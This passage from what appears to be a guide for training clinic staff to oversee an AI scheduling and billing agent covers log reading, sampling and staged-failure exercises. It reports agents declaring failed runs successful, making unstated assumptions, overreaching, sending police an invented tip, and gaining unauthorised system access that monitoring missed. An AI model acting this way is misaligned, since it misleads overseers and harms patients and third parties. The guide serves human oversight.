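Staff can find the other fault by looking for assumptions. A courier collects the clinic's blood samples at 11:00, so a test at 11:40 is too late. The collection time is in the file that the agent tried to open in line 3. The software refused because the clinic had removed the agent's access to the shared drive, and the agent carried on as if any nurse appointment would do. A refusal deserves a second look because the agent has to continue without whatever it was looking for. The practice manager could add the collection time to the agent's standing instructions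 without restoring access to the whole drive.

In lines 6 and 11, the agent confirmed only that the calendar and mail programs had done what it requested. These lines may reassure a reader because the agent seems to have checked its own work. The closing message is right about the new time and the balance, but someone still has to phone patient C, find an earlier time for the test and move the doctor's appointment.

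The permission settings would not have prevented either fault, and the move would not have triggered an approval prompt, because moving a patient's own appointment is routine. Reading the log takes three minutes at 15 seconds a line, and opening the other records takes perhaps two more.

### How well people check an agent's work

The closest experiments are three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mostly at Microsoft Research. In each study, 12 employees of a large technology company checked traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. The traces included screenshots of the pages the agent had visited.

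In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and checked the results using the ordinary trace. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

The faulty pizza order shows why the procedure includes an independent record. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket on the website held two. The aquarium task shows why staff should look for assumptions. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

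The second study replaced the long trace with shorter displays. Participants judged three finished answers with each display, two of them wrong, and could still open the full trace:

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Short text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
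| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The list of requirements worked best, though people also spent the longest on it. Each display had its own tasks, so easier tasks may explain part of the difference.

People's reasons for accepting wrong answers are more useful to a trainer than the percentages. They often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Patient C's log would also look reasonable, because each line follows sensibly from the one before. This is a good reason not to teach staff to read a log from top to bottom and ask whether it makes sense.

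For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements with the full trace and linked the two. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new design and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new design and 72.9% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new design did not help them find more errors.

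The new design also made people more confident when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers had placed the ticks by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it.

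A clinic's supplier may well offer a similar checklist, and the practice manager should ask what produces each tick. A tick is an independent check if software sets it after checking the calendar, but if it comes from the agent's account, it adds no information to the closing message, even though people trust its colour.

These results may not carry over well to a reception desk. The participants worked in technology, the second and third studies used only questions whose answers could be looked up, and the models (GPT-4o in the second study, GPT-5 in the third) are now old. Receptionists have less experience with agents, but they know their own calendar far better than the participants knew the aquarium's prices. Because each study had only 12 people, the studies are more useful for showing how checking goes wrong than for measuring how often it does.

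### Choices the agent does not mention

Unstated assumptions seem to be a common problem with agents that operate a computer. *Just Do It!?* (2026) describes three prevalent patterns in which such agents pursue a goal regardless of the circumstances, one of which is making assumptions and decisions under ambiguity.

Consequential choices that an agent makes without raising them with the user are hard to find, even for other AI systems. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether eight language models could identify such choices by a coding agent. Part of the test used 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. Each model was given the record up to the objection and had to identify the decision and the evidence for it. None scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure for these sessions, even with a method that organised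 the evidence for them.

The test covered software work and had no human readers, so it can't show how well a receptionist would do. But it suggests that the clinic shouldn't count on a second AI system to find assumptions.

Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from an analysis, which changes the group of people the analysis describes. The same could happen at the clinic if someone asked an agent to email every patient due for a flu vaccination and it skipped anyone without a date of birth on file. Every email in the log would be correct, but the log would have no emails to the skipped patients. A receptionist could find the omission by comparing the number of emails with the number of patients due.

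Staff can learn where an agent tends to make assumptions. It has to guess when the request leaves something open, when a search returns no match or several, and when a tool call is refused. A trainer can have staff mark those lines in a log and then ask what the agent did next. In patient C's log, the refusal in line 3 leads directly to the courier problem.

### Why the summary comes last

Agents often end a failed run by reporting success. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of jobs on a desktop computer. The agent fully completed 290. Of the 71 failures, 64 (90%) ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it.

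The 90% is the share of failures that the agent reported as successes. Most of its success reports were true (267 of 331, or 81%).

A reader still could hardly tell good runs from bad ones by whether the agent claimed success. Of the 331 runs that ended with such a claim, 19% had failed, compared with 23% of the 30 that ended without one. A more reliable agent's success reports would mostly be true, but if it still reported success every time, they would be no more help in identifying the runs that failed.

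*An agent's account of its own work is not evidence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same pattern in a test of 160 runs, where the agent reported every failure as a success. Software caught the failures by comparing the final state of the web page with a condition that was fixed before the run and that the agent never saw. The clinic could ask its supplier for a similar check. For example, after the agent moves a blood test, software could check that the patient has exactly one test booked and that any results appointment comes after it.

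Kumar and colleagues also found that failed runs often contained signs of trouble that the final report left out. Only three of the 64 false success claims acknowledged any obstacle. In 83% of the failed runs, the agent had written something like "not working" or "different approach" along the way, compared with 45% of the successful ones. In one run, the agent wrote that it "should declare the task as infeasible", then reported the task as done. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate deception.

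These phrases come from the agent's running commentary, which a clinic's product may not display. In a plain action log, staff can look for repeated attempts and refusals instead. Successful runs also contain these, so they are a reason to read further but don't prove that anything went wrong.

### What hospitals do with access logs

Hospitals have long had a similar problem with their own employees. Their software logs who opens a patient's record and when, but not why. A compliance officer then has to find the improper cases among a huge number of ordinary ones.

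One solution is to have software look for the reason behind each access. *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013) describes a system that tries to do this, partly by using the patient's diagnosis. For example, a cancer nurse who opens a cancer patient's record probably has a good reason. The software filters out the accesses it can explain, so the officer has fewer to read.

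Fabbri's later summary in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) gives the share filtered out as 95–99%. It also promotes a company set up around the method, so the figure may be too high.

At the clinic, the explanation could be as simple as "this patient wrote in today". If the agent opened 200 records a day and that rule explained 97% of them, someone would have six left to check. Patient B's record, which the agent opened only because patient A had the same surname, would have stood out.

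Patient C's run would pass the filter, because the agent had a good reason to open every record. Filtering helps staff check whose records the agent read, but it can't find a badly chosen appointment. Shortening the list also doesn't make the officer better at judging the entries that remain, so staff would still need training to decide whether an unexplained access was improper.

### How many runs to read

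At five minutes each, half an hour a day is enough for six of the clinic's 120 daily runs. If a fraction *p* of all runs are faulty and staff pick *n* runs at random, the chance that at least one of them is faulty is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Runs read | Reading time | Chance of meeting a fault if 1% of runs are faulty | Chance if 10% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 minutes | 6% | 47% |
| 30 | 2.5 hours | 26% | 96% |
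| 300 | 25 hours | 95% | Over 99% |

The 10% column matches the earlier example of 12 overreach actions a day, if each happened in a different run. Staff who read runs at random will find faults that common within days, but random reading is a poor way to find rare ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of runs, they would have to read 300 runs, which is the agent's entire output for two and a half days.

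Staff can also read a faulty run and miss the fault, since people can look at a line without taking it in. Participants in the third Microsoft study caught about half of the wrong answers. If receptionists did the same, reading 30 runs would give them a 14% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of runs, and they would need to read about 600 runs for a 95% chance.

A practice manager could easily read too much into a clean sample. If 1% of runs are faulty, a random sample of 30 will contain no faulty runs about three times out of four. Thirty clean runs are good evidence against a fault rate of 10%, but weak evidence against a rate of 1%, which would still mean more than one faulty run a day.

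Staff are more likely to come across a faulty run if they choose runs by the consequences of the agent's actions. Suppose 1% of the 120 daily runs are faulty, and the 24 runs that contain a refund, a deletion or an unusual email account for 60% of the faulty ones. About 3% of such runs would then be faulty. A sample of 30 would have a 60% chance of including a faulty run, compared with 26% for 30 runs chosen at random, and a sample of about 100 would have a 95% chance.

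The 60% figure is invented, and the advantage depends on it. If only 20% of the faults were in the consequential runs, reading those runs would find no more faults than reading runs at random, although the faults found would probably matter more.

Reading only consequential runs would also miss faults in runs that look routine, as patient C's did. The clinic could choose four of its six daily runs by consequence and two at random. The random ones will rarely contain a fault, but over several months they give the manager a fair estimate of how often the agent goes wrong, which a hand-picked sample can't.

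Length may be another useful signal. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, failed runs were about 2.4 times as long as successful ones. Their alarm, which watches for several signs of trouble during a run, caught 42% of the failures and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the successful runs. At those rates, if 1% of runs were faulty, the clinic would get about eight alarms a day, and one in 16 would be real. That is roughly six times better than picking runs at random, and staff could read all eight logs in 40 minutes. However, the alarm was weak on failures that happen quickly and without visible difficulty, which would include attaching a letter to the wrong patient's email.

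### A false tip to the police

Staff also have to read the right entry soon enough for it to be useful. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model was in a test where it made up and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including a police page with a tip form.

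Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid filling in and sending a form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description.

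The police website's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days later. The company considered the real-world impact of this and similar cases minimal. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

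A reader who began with actions that changed something would have found the tip quickly, because submitting a form affects the outside world. Comparing the tip with the task would have helped less, since the task was to do things on random pages. Clinic staff can compare the log with something more specific, a patient's message. They should be warier of open-ended requests such as "tidy up next month's calendar", where almost any action could count as part of the task.

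Anthropic produces far more logs than people can read, so it has to search them with software, which can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for test runs in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluation organisation METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. It then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter picked out. This search found no other incident as severe.

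The January incident went unnoticed for months partly because its transcript was not among those searched. A clinic can miss incidents in the same way if, for example, the supplier's log viewer leaves out runs that crashed or that someone started by hand. Before staff choose what to read, the manager should compare the number of runs in the log with the number of messages and requests the agent received.

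Clinic staff should read their sample every day, because many of the agent's faults need to be caught by a certain day. Someone who reads patient C's run by Thursday can save the patient a wasted visit on Friday, while a weekly review might find the fault only afterwards. Staff should start with runs that affect the next few days.

After its investigation, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. A clinic that can't spare anyone to read logs could similarly limit the agent to drafting replies and proposing appointments until someone is available.

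## Practising on staged failures

A staged failure is a fault that a trainer places in an exercise so that staff can practise noticing faults before one affects a patient. Receptionists who can find a fault in a log during a lesson, when they know there is one, may still miss one at work, where nearly all runs are fine and the phone is often ringing.

The best evidence for practising on staged failures comes from experiments in Berlin on older automation. Practice helped a good deal, but mostly with the kind of failure that people had practised on.

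### Learning not to rely on an alarm

People make two kinds of error with an automated aid. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, such as when a receptionist overlooks an unanswered message because no prompt appeared. A commission error is following the aid when it is wrong, such as when a receptionist approves an email to the wrong patient because the agent proposed it.

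In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check all of this by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They also had two small jobs to do at the same time, including writing down a reading every minute.

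On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and fix faults without the aid. On the second, they practised with it for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. It worked perfectly for half of them, but did not report two of the ten faults for the other half. That second group wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute unit.

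The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, did not respond to the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| Error in the test | Students who had only had a warning | Students who had met silent faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first silent fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed the second silent fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

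The groups were small, so the first row amounts to roughly 8 people in 10 compared with 2 in 11. The gap had almost gone by the second silent fault, probably because the students who had only been warned had by then experienced one themselves. That one failure seems to have taught them what the warning had not, and a clinic would prefer its staff to have that experience in an exercise.

The last row matters most for designing a course. Students who had learned not to rely on the aid to raise an alarm looked up more information while no alarm was showing (19 clicks a minute, against 14 in the other group), but they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis.

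An earlier experiment in the same laboratory found the reverse. Bahner and colleagues report that students who were given wrong diagnoses during training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no extra checking when the aid reported nothing. They conclude that training should include a failure of each function that people rely on.

### One early mistake by the aid

Two years later, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) looked more closely at wrong diagnoses. Its 88 engineering students used a newer version of the same simulation and first had to pass a test of finding faults by hand. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. For half the students, it had also been wrong once at the start of the session.

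Nine of the 44 students (20.4%) who had not seen the aid fail before followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 (4.5%) who had. The difference is statistically significant, but by a rough calculation the true reduction could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 percentage points. It made no clear difference whether the aid had been right five or 20 times before the mistake.

The early failure also reduced the students' trust in the aid, and that trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. Among the students who worked with the aid for longest, those who had seen the early failure still looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the others. This suggests that clinic staff can regain trust in a useful agent and still check its work.

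### Looking without seeing

Of the 11 students who followed a wrong diagnosis in the 2010 experiment, six had skipped some of the evidence, but five had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. When the researchers asked those five what they had seen, four could not say correctly, including three who reported a normal nitrogen flow when the screen had shown a much lower one. The fifth had understood that the evidence contradicted the diagnosis but followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

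Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found the same thing in an experiment with 56 students, 42 of whom had an aid. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Eleven of those who followed it had looked at all the necessary evidence. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose.

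The students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings stopped matching the diagnosis. Those who missed it moved through them at their normal speed. (The 2012 article also describes an experiment with 88 students, but this appears to be the 2010 one again, so it doesn't count as a replication.)

A trainer who watches a receptionist open the patient's record before approving an email may conclude too soon that the check has worked. In exercises, staff should have to state what they found, such as the address in the record or the amount of the refund. Nobody appears to have tested whether this prevents staff from looking at information without taking it in, but it lets the trainer detect when that happens.

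Checks should also be short. Manzey and colleagues found that students completed 97.6% of the steps for diagnoses they could confirm with two readings, but 91.1% when they also had to operate the system and watch what happened.

### Whether training can prevent these errors

The most prominent review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), seems to contradict the experiments. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice alone does not overcome automation complacency (checking an automated system too little because it usually works). They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias (relying on an aid instead of checking for oneself). Experts are susceptible to both.

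The review and the Berlin experiments disagree less than they seem to, and Manzey was an author of both. The review's phrase "simple practice" probably means more time with the same automation, and students who had only that also did badly in Berlin. Instructions did little there either, since every student had been warned to cross-check. Experience of failures made errors less common but did not prevent them all. About one in five of the students who had practised on silent faults still missed any given one in the test. In their 2012 article, Manzey and colleagues cite the review when they suggest using experience of failures in training.

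It is still unclear how long the protection lasts. The Berlin students faced the critical failure within hours of the earlier one, while a receptionist may go for weeks without seeing the agent make a serious mistake. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that these effects normally develop over months and years. Their students were also young engineers who had recently learned to do the whole job by hand, and each experiment included only one or two failures of each type.

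A later experiment with a similar simulation left a longer gap, of a week, between training and testing. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with one of three versions of an aid, which either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. All of them then met both types of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults relied on it heavily when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses caused many more errors than missed faults, and the differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test. These results support the finding that practice protects people only against the type of failure they practised on, and raise the possibility that it makes them more vulnerable to another type.

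Nobody appears to have repeated any of these experiments with office staff or AI agents. A clinic can reasonably expect staged failures to help, but staff will probably still miss some faults, and the benefit may not last without further practice.

### Making practice less predictable

Pilots have a similar problem. They rehearse emergencies that may never happen to them, and they usually know in advance which one is coming. In a flight-simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in an aircraft type most of them did not normally fly. Ten practised each failure in its own block, and the instructor told them beforehand what would go wrong. For the other ten, the instructor mixed the failures and varied details such as the timing and the wind. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and got an explanation after their first attempt.

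The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice. But in a surprise test that combined an engine failure with a rudder failure, nine of its ten pilots landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had known what to expect while practising. Both groups had practised for about the same time.

Varied practice gave the pilots no significant advantage when they faced a faulty speed indicator, which neither group had practised on. So variety seems to help people handle new versions of a familiar problem, but it probably won't prepare them for an unrelated one. The pilots were tested soon after practising, so this experiment can't show whether the advantage lasts.

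The clinic's trainer should therefore mix the types of failure, change the details each time and explain the fault only after staff have tried to find it. If a receptionist catches an email sent to the wrong patient in one exercise, the next should contain a wrong refund or a missing appointment, and a later one a different misdirected email.

Exercises should also include other work that competes for people's attention. According to earlier research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), complacency may arise only when people have manual work to do at the same time. People seem to favour the manual work, and putting the automated task in the middle of the screen did not solve the problem. When they only had to watch the automation, its reliability made no difference to how complacent they were. A receptionist who catches every fault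 in a quiet meeting room may therefore miss the same faults at the front desk, so at least part of the practice should include phone calls and visitors.

### An exercise grid for the clinic

The clinic's agent can fail in more ways than the Berlin aid, and staff encounter its failures both while it is working and afterwards in the action log. The grid below gives one example for each combination of failure type and setting. The examples assume that the clinic has already narrowed the agent's permissions.

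| Type of failure | Met live | Met in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Permission fault | The agent asks to email a letter to an address that is not in the patient's record, although the software should block such requests | The agent opened a second patient's billing record, and the result reads "Success" where there should be a refusal |
| Overreach | A patient wants a copy of one receipt, and the agent asks to attach their whole billing history | A patient asked to move one appointment, and the agent moved their follow-up visit as well |
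| False success report | The agent writes that a refund has gone through and asks to send the patient a receipt, but the billing system shows no refund | The closing message reads "Patient informed", but the mail system refused the message |
| Silent omission | A patient's message sits in the inbox for half an hour, and the agent never starts a run | The agent cancelled an appointment, did not book the new one and marked the message as dealt with |

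A silent omission resembles the silent faults in the Berlin experiments, because nothing alerts the receptionist. Overreach and false success reports are more like the wrong diagnoses, because the agent presents something plausible that a person has to reject. Permission faults have no equivalent in those experiments. Refusing one request leaves the setting wrong for every other run, so staff should also pause the agent and report the setting.

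Most of the failures on the clinic's syllabus fit one of these rows. Ignoring a standing instruction does not, so the clinic should add a row for it. Nobody knows how finely to divide the types of failure. The Berlin results show that practice on silence did not carry over to wrong diagnoses, but they can't show whether practice on wrong recipients carries over to wrong refunds. Using at least two different examples in each box is an easy precaution.

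The case for practising each failure both live and in the log rests partly on research with AI models. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well models could correct another agent's mistakes in the simulated back office of an online shop. In one version, the model saw a complete run and was told that it had failed. In the other, it saw the run as it happened, without being told how it would end. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest of five models at preventing them live, with a gap of 14.5 points on the same runs.

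People may not show the same pattern, but the two tasks differ for them in the same way. Someone reading a log after a complaint already knows that something went wrong, while someone answering a permission prompt must first suspect a problem.

### Turning a real run into an exercise

An exercise needs a sandbox, like the test copy of the clinic's systems in the drill on stopping the agent. It also needs a known answer, so that the trainer can mark a decision without argument. *ReplayRCA* is a useful model for both. Its simulated shop has customers, orders, refunds, documents and an outbox, and the researchers can restore it to its exact state before any step of a recorded run. Software then compares the final state with the correct one, checking each refund to the penny.

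A practice manager and the agent's supplier could build an exercise in much the same way:

1. Choose a run from the clinic's own log, preferably an ordinary one, and replace every detail that could identify the patient.
2. Save the calendar, mailbox and billing records as they stood before the run.
3. Write down the correct result before adding any fault, such as "one appointment on Thursday, no refund, one email to this address".
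4. Change one thing to create the fault, then make the other records agree with it. If the mail system refused a message, the sent folder must not contain it.
5. Keep a version of a similar run without a fault.
6. Have an experienced colleague try both versions. If the colleague can't find the fault with the records available, or finds a second one that nobody intended, the exercise needs more work.

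The fifth step keeps staff from coming to expect a fault in every exercise. Canale and Soulis mixed 25 successful runs with 62 failures and matched them so that neither the kind of task nor its difficulty revealed the result. They concede that the agent's style might still have revealed it, because most of the successful runs came from one agent. Staff could pick up similar clues if, for example, all the faulty logs at the clinic were longer than the others or had been typed by the same person.

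The sixth step matters because some failures are harder to correct than they look. In *ReplayRCA*, 13 models tried to repair failures with a single action, and all 13 were unsuccessful on the same five of the 62 failures.

Its tasks also suggest faults to stage in an office. Many of the tasks depend on noticing a single fact that is easy to miss, such as a second customer with the same name, an out-of-date policy stored beside the current one, or a memo with a dull title that changes the promised delivery dates. At the clinic, a staged log might show the agent following last year's rules for late cancellations, though every line would look reasonable.

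For log reading and the first prompts, a recording is better than a working agent. It shows every trainee the same actions, while a working agent might not repeat the mistake. Canale and Soulis had the same difficulty, so they kept only failures that recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts. But a recording can't react when someone refuses an action. For later exercises, the supplier should set up the sandbox so that the agent carries on after a refusal. A receptionist who refuses to let the agent attach the whole billing history to an email might then see the agent paste it into the body instead.

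A clinic whose supplier won't provide a sandbox can still do the log half on paper, using logs and screenshots of the calendar, billing and mail records. For the live half, a colleague could hand staff printed prompts at the front desk. This is cruder, but it still makes staff compare a request with a record. The clinic should replace the exercises when the agent or its screens change noticeably, so that staff practise on the product they use.

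### Giving feedback

Trainees who miss a staged failure and are never told about it may conclude that the run was fine. In the Berlin simulation, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so students soon discovered the mistake. An email to the wrong patient triggers no such signal, so the trainer has to tell trainees what they missed.

On the first day, the trainer should stop after each fault, whether or not the receptionist caught it. The trainer asks what the receptionist looked at and what it showed, before revealing the answer. This separates three problems that need different help:

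- Someone who never opened the billing record needs to learn which record to check.
- Someone who opened it but remembers the wrong amount needs to slow down and say the figure aloud.
- Someone who saw the right amount and approved the action anyway may have misunderstood the rule, or may have assumed that the agent knew better.

Later in training, feedback can come at the end of a session, because patients and callers won't wait for it at work. It should cover good runs that staff refused as well as faults they missed, so that a receptionist can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

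A running score may not help people judge how far to trust the agent. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes an experiment in which people got immediate feedback on their performance with an automated aid whose reliability changed over time. Trust fell in both groups and did not follow the changes in reliability. This gives little reason to think that scores alone would make trust more accurate, though it does not show that feedback caused the fall. Feedback at the clinic should mostly be about the particular fault and the record that would have revealed it.

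### How many faults to include

If a trainer puts a fault in every second run, staff will get plenty of practice but may conclude that the agent is useless. People already tend to underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, possibly because they expect a machine to be perfect and react strongly when it isn't. A receptionist who distrusts the agent too much will refuse legitimate refunds and redo bookings that were correct, which uses up the time the agent was meant to save.

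Too few faults cause the opposite problem. If 1% of the clinic's runs are faulty, a session with a realistic fault rate would need about 100 runs to include one fault, and about 800 to fill each of the grid's eight boxes once. Exercises therefore need a higher fault rate than real work. The Berlin students met silent faults in two of ten practice cases, which is a sensible starting point, though it hasn't been shown to be the best rate.

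The trainer can limit the distrust in two ways. The first is to tell staff that the exercises contain far more faults than they will meet at work, and to show them the clinic's own figures if it has any. Telling them is probably not enough, since a warning alone did so little in Berlin. The second is to make faults less frequent as the course goes on, so that staff see the agent do well. If receptionists respond as the students did in 2010, a run of good work should restore much of their trust without making them check less.

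### A proposed two-day schedule

The schedule below is an untested proposal for staff who have already had the lessons on permissions, prompts and logs. It takes three hours on each of two mornings, a week apart, so that the trainer can see on the second morning what staff have forgotten.

| Day | Time | Activity | Runs | Staged failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | Review of the diagram, the agent's current permissions and who decides what | None | None |
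| 1 | 30 minutes | Live runs in a quiet room, with feedback after each fault | 20 | 4, one of each type |
| 1 | 15 minutes | Break | None | None |
| 1 | 60 minutes | Log reading, with feedback after each fault | 8 | 4, one of each type |
| 1 | 30 minutes | Drill on stopping an agent that is emailing the wrong times | 1 | The drill itself |
| 1 | 15 minutes | Discussion of how often the real agent fails | None | None |
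| 2 | 60 minutes | Live runs at a mock front desk, with phone calls and visitors | 40 | 4 new ones, in random order |
| 2 | 30 minutes | Feedback on the live runs, including good actions that staff refused | None | None |
| 2 | 15 minutes | Break | None | None |
| 2 | 60 minutes | Log reading, in random order and without help | 12 | 4 new ones |
| 2 | 15 minutes | Feedback on the logs | None | None |

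Excluding the drill, staff see 80 runs, of which 16 (20%) are faulty. The share of faulty runs falls from 29% on the first day to 15% on the second. Each box in the grid is used twice, with different details. The trainer should not say how many faults a session contains, or staff will stop looking once they have found all four.

On the second day, receptionists should also finish by hand at least two of the jobs they interrupt. In the 2012 experiment, students whose aid both diagnosed and repaired faults did not get better at stabilising the system themselves, but students with other aids did. A receptionist who has not moved an appointment manually for months may hesitate to take over from the agent or make a new mistake while correcting the old one.

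The clinic can't close its front desk for two mornings, so it would have to train one or two people at a time. This takes more of the trainer's time but makes it easier to see who checked what. A colleague needs to play the callers and visitors at the mock front desk, and their questions should be realistic enough that ignoring them feels rude.

If the clinic can spare only one morning, it should keep all eight boxes and use one example of each, with at least some run live at the mock front desk. Dropping one type of failure to practise another more would save as much time, but the Berlin results suggest that staff would be badly prepared for the missing type.

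## Testing staff before and during the job

The clinic should test staff before they start overseeing the agent and keep testing them in small ways afterwards. The trainer's impression of them after two mornings of practice isn't enough to decide who may approve refunds and emails alone, and it will soon be out of date.

### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what the job requires:

| Measure | How to score it at the clinic |
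|---|---|
| Faults caught | Share of staged faults that the person refused, corrected or reported |
| Proper actions refused | Share of sound requests that the person turned down |
| Time | Typical seconds per prompt and minutes per log, compared with the time the job allows |
| Quality of escalation | Whether the right person heard soon enough and with the necessary facts, and whether the case needed escalating at all |
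| Confidence against accuracy | How often the person was right about the cases they felt sure of |

A test can easily leave out escalation, because a trainee who has spotted the fault seems to have passed already. Suppose the agent has emailed patient B's letter to patient A. A trainee who tells the practice manager that "the agent is playing up" has told the wrong person and left out what happened. The data protection lead can act at once if the trainee calls and identifies both patients, the letter and the time.

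Faster work is not necessarily better work. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They were not typing for 62% of the time when they succeeded and 43% when they failed, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A manager who rates staff by how much they click or type could easily give the most careful person a low score.

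To measure confidence, the trainer can ask staff after each case how sure they are, as a percentage. Someone who is right on only six of the ten cases they called "90% sure" is overconfident. Checking an AI's answers does not always reduce overconfidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested also raised confidence without making people meaningfully more accurate.

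Asking people how thoroughly they checked may be more useful. Sixteen of the programmers caught one hidden fault and missed another, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher (out of 5) on the task where they caught the fault. A rating was informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, so ratings can't show which of two receptionists is more careful.

Course completion measures none of the five. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who all had to complete security training every year. Employees who had finished it within the past month were about as likely to click on a fake phishing email as those who were overdue. A feeling of control is no better a measure, since Yan's participants felt similarly in control under designs that blocked very different amounts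 of overreach.

### What 18 out of 20 means

Suppose a receptionist catches 18 of 20 staged faults. The obvious conclusion is that they catch 90% of faults, but 20 cases are too few to establish that. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a score:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share (0.9), *n* is the number of cases (20), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the receptionist could be missing anywhere from three faults in a hundred to three in ten. Catching 180 faults out of 200 would narrow the interval to between 85% and 93%, but no clinic can spare the time for a 200-fault test.

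A pass mark has the same problem. If the clinic requires 16 out of 20, someone who catches 70% of faults on average will pass about one time in four, and someone who catches 90% will fail about one time in 23. The clinic can use the test to identify people who have badly misunderstood the job, but not to certify that anyone is good at it.

These figures also hold only if the test cases resemble the faults staff will meet at work. Even with a narrow interval, a score on easy cases would be a poor guide to how staff handle hard ones.

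### Skill and caution

A receptionist who refuses every request will catch all 20 faults. The test therefore also needs sound requests, perhaps 40, to reveal blanket refusal, and a way to combine the scores on faulty and sound requests.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of a problem among ordinary activity. Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell bad from good (sensitivity) from how readily they call something bad (response tendency). The usual measure of sensitivity is d-prime:

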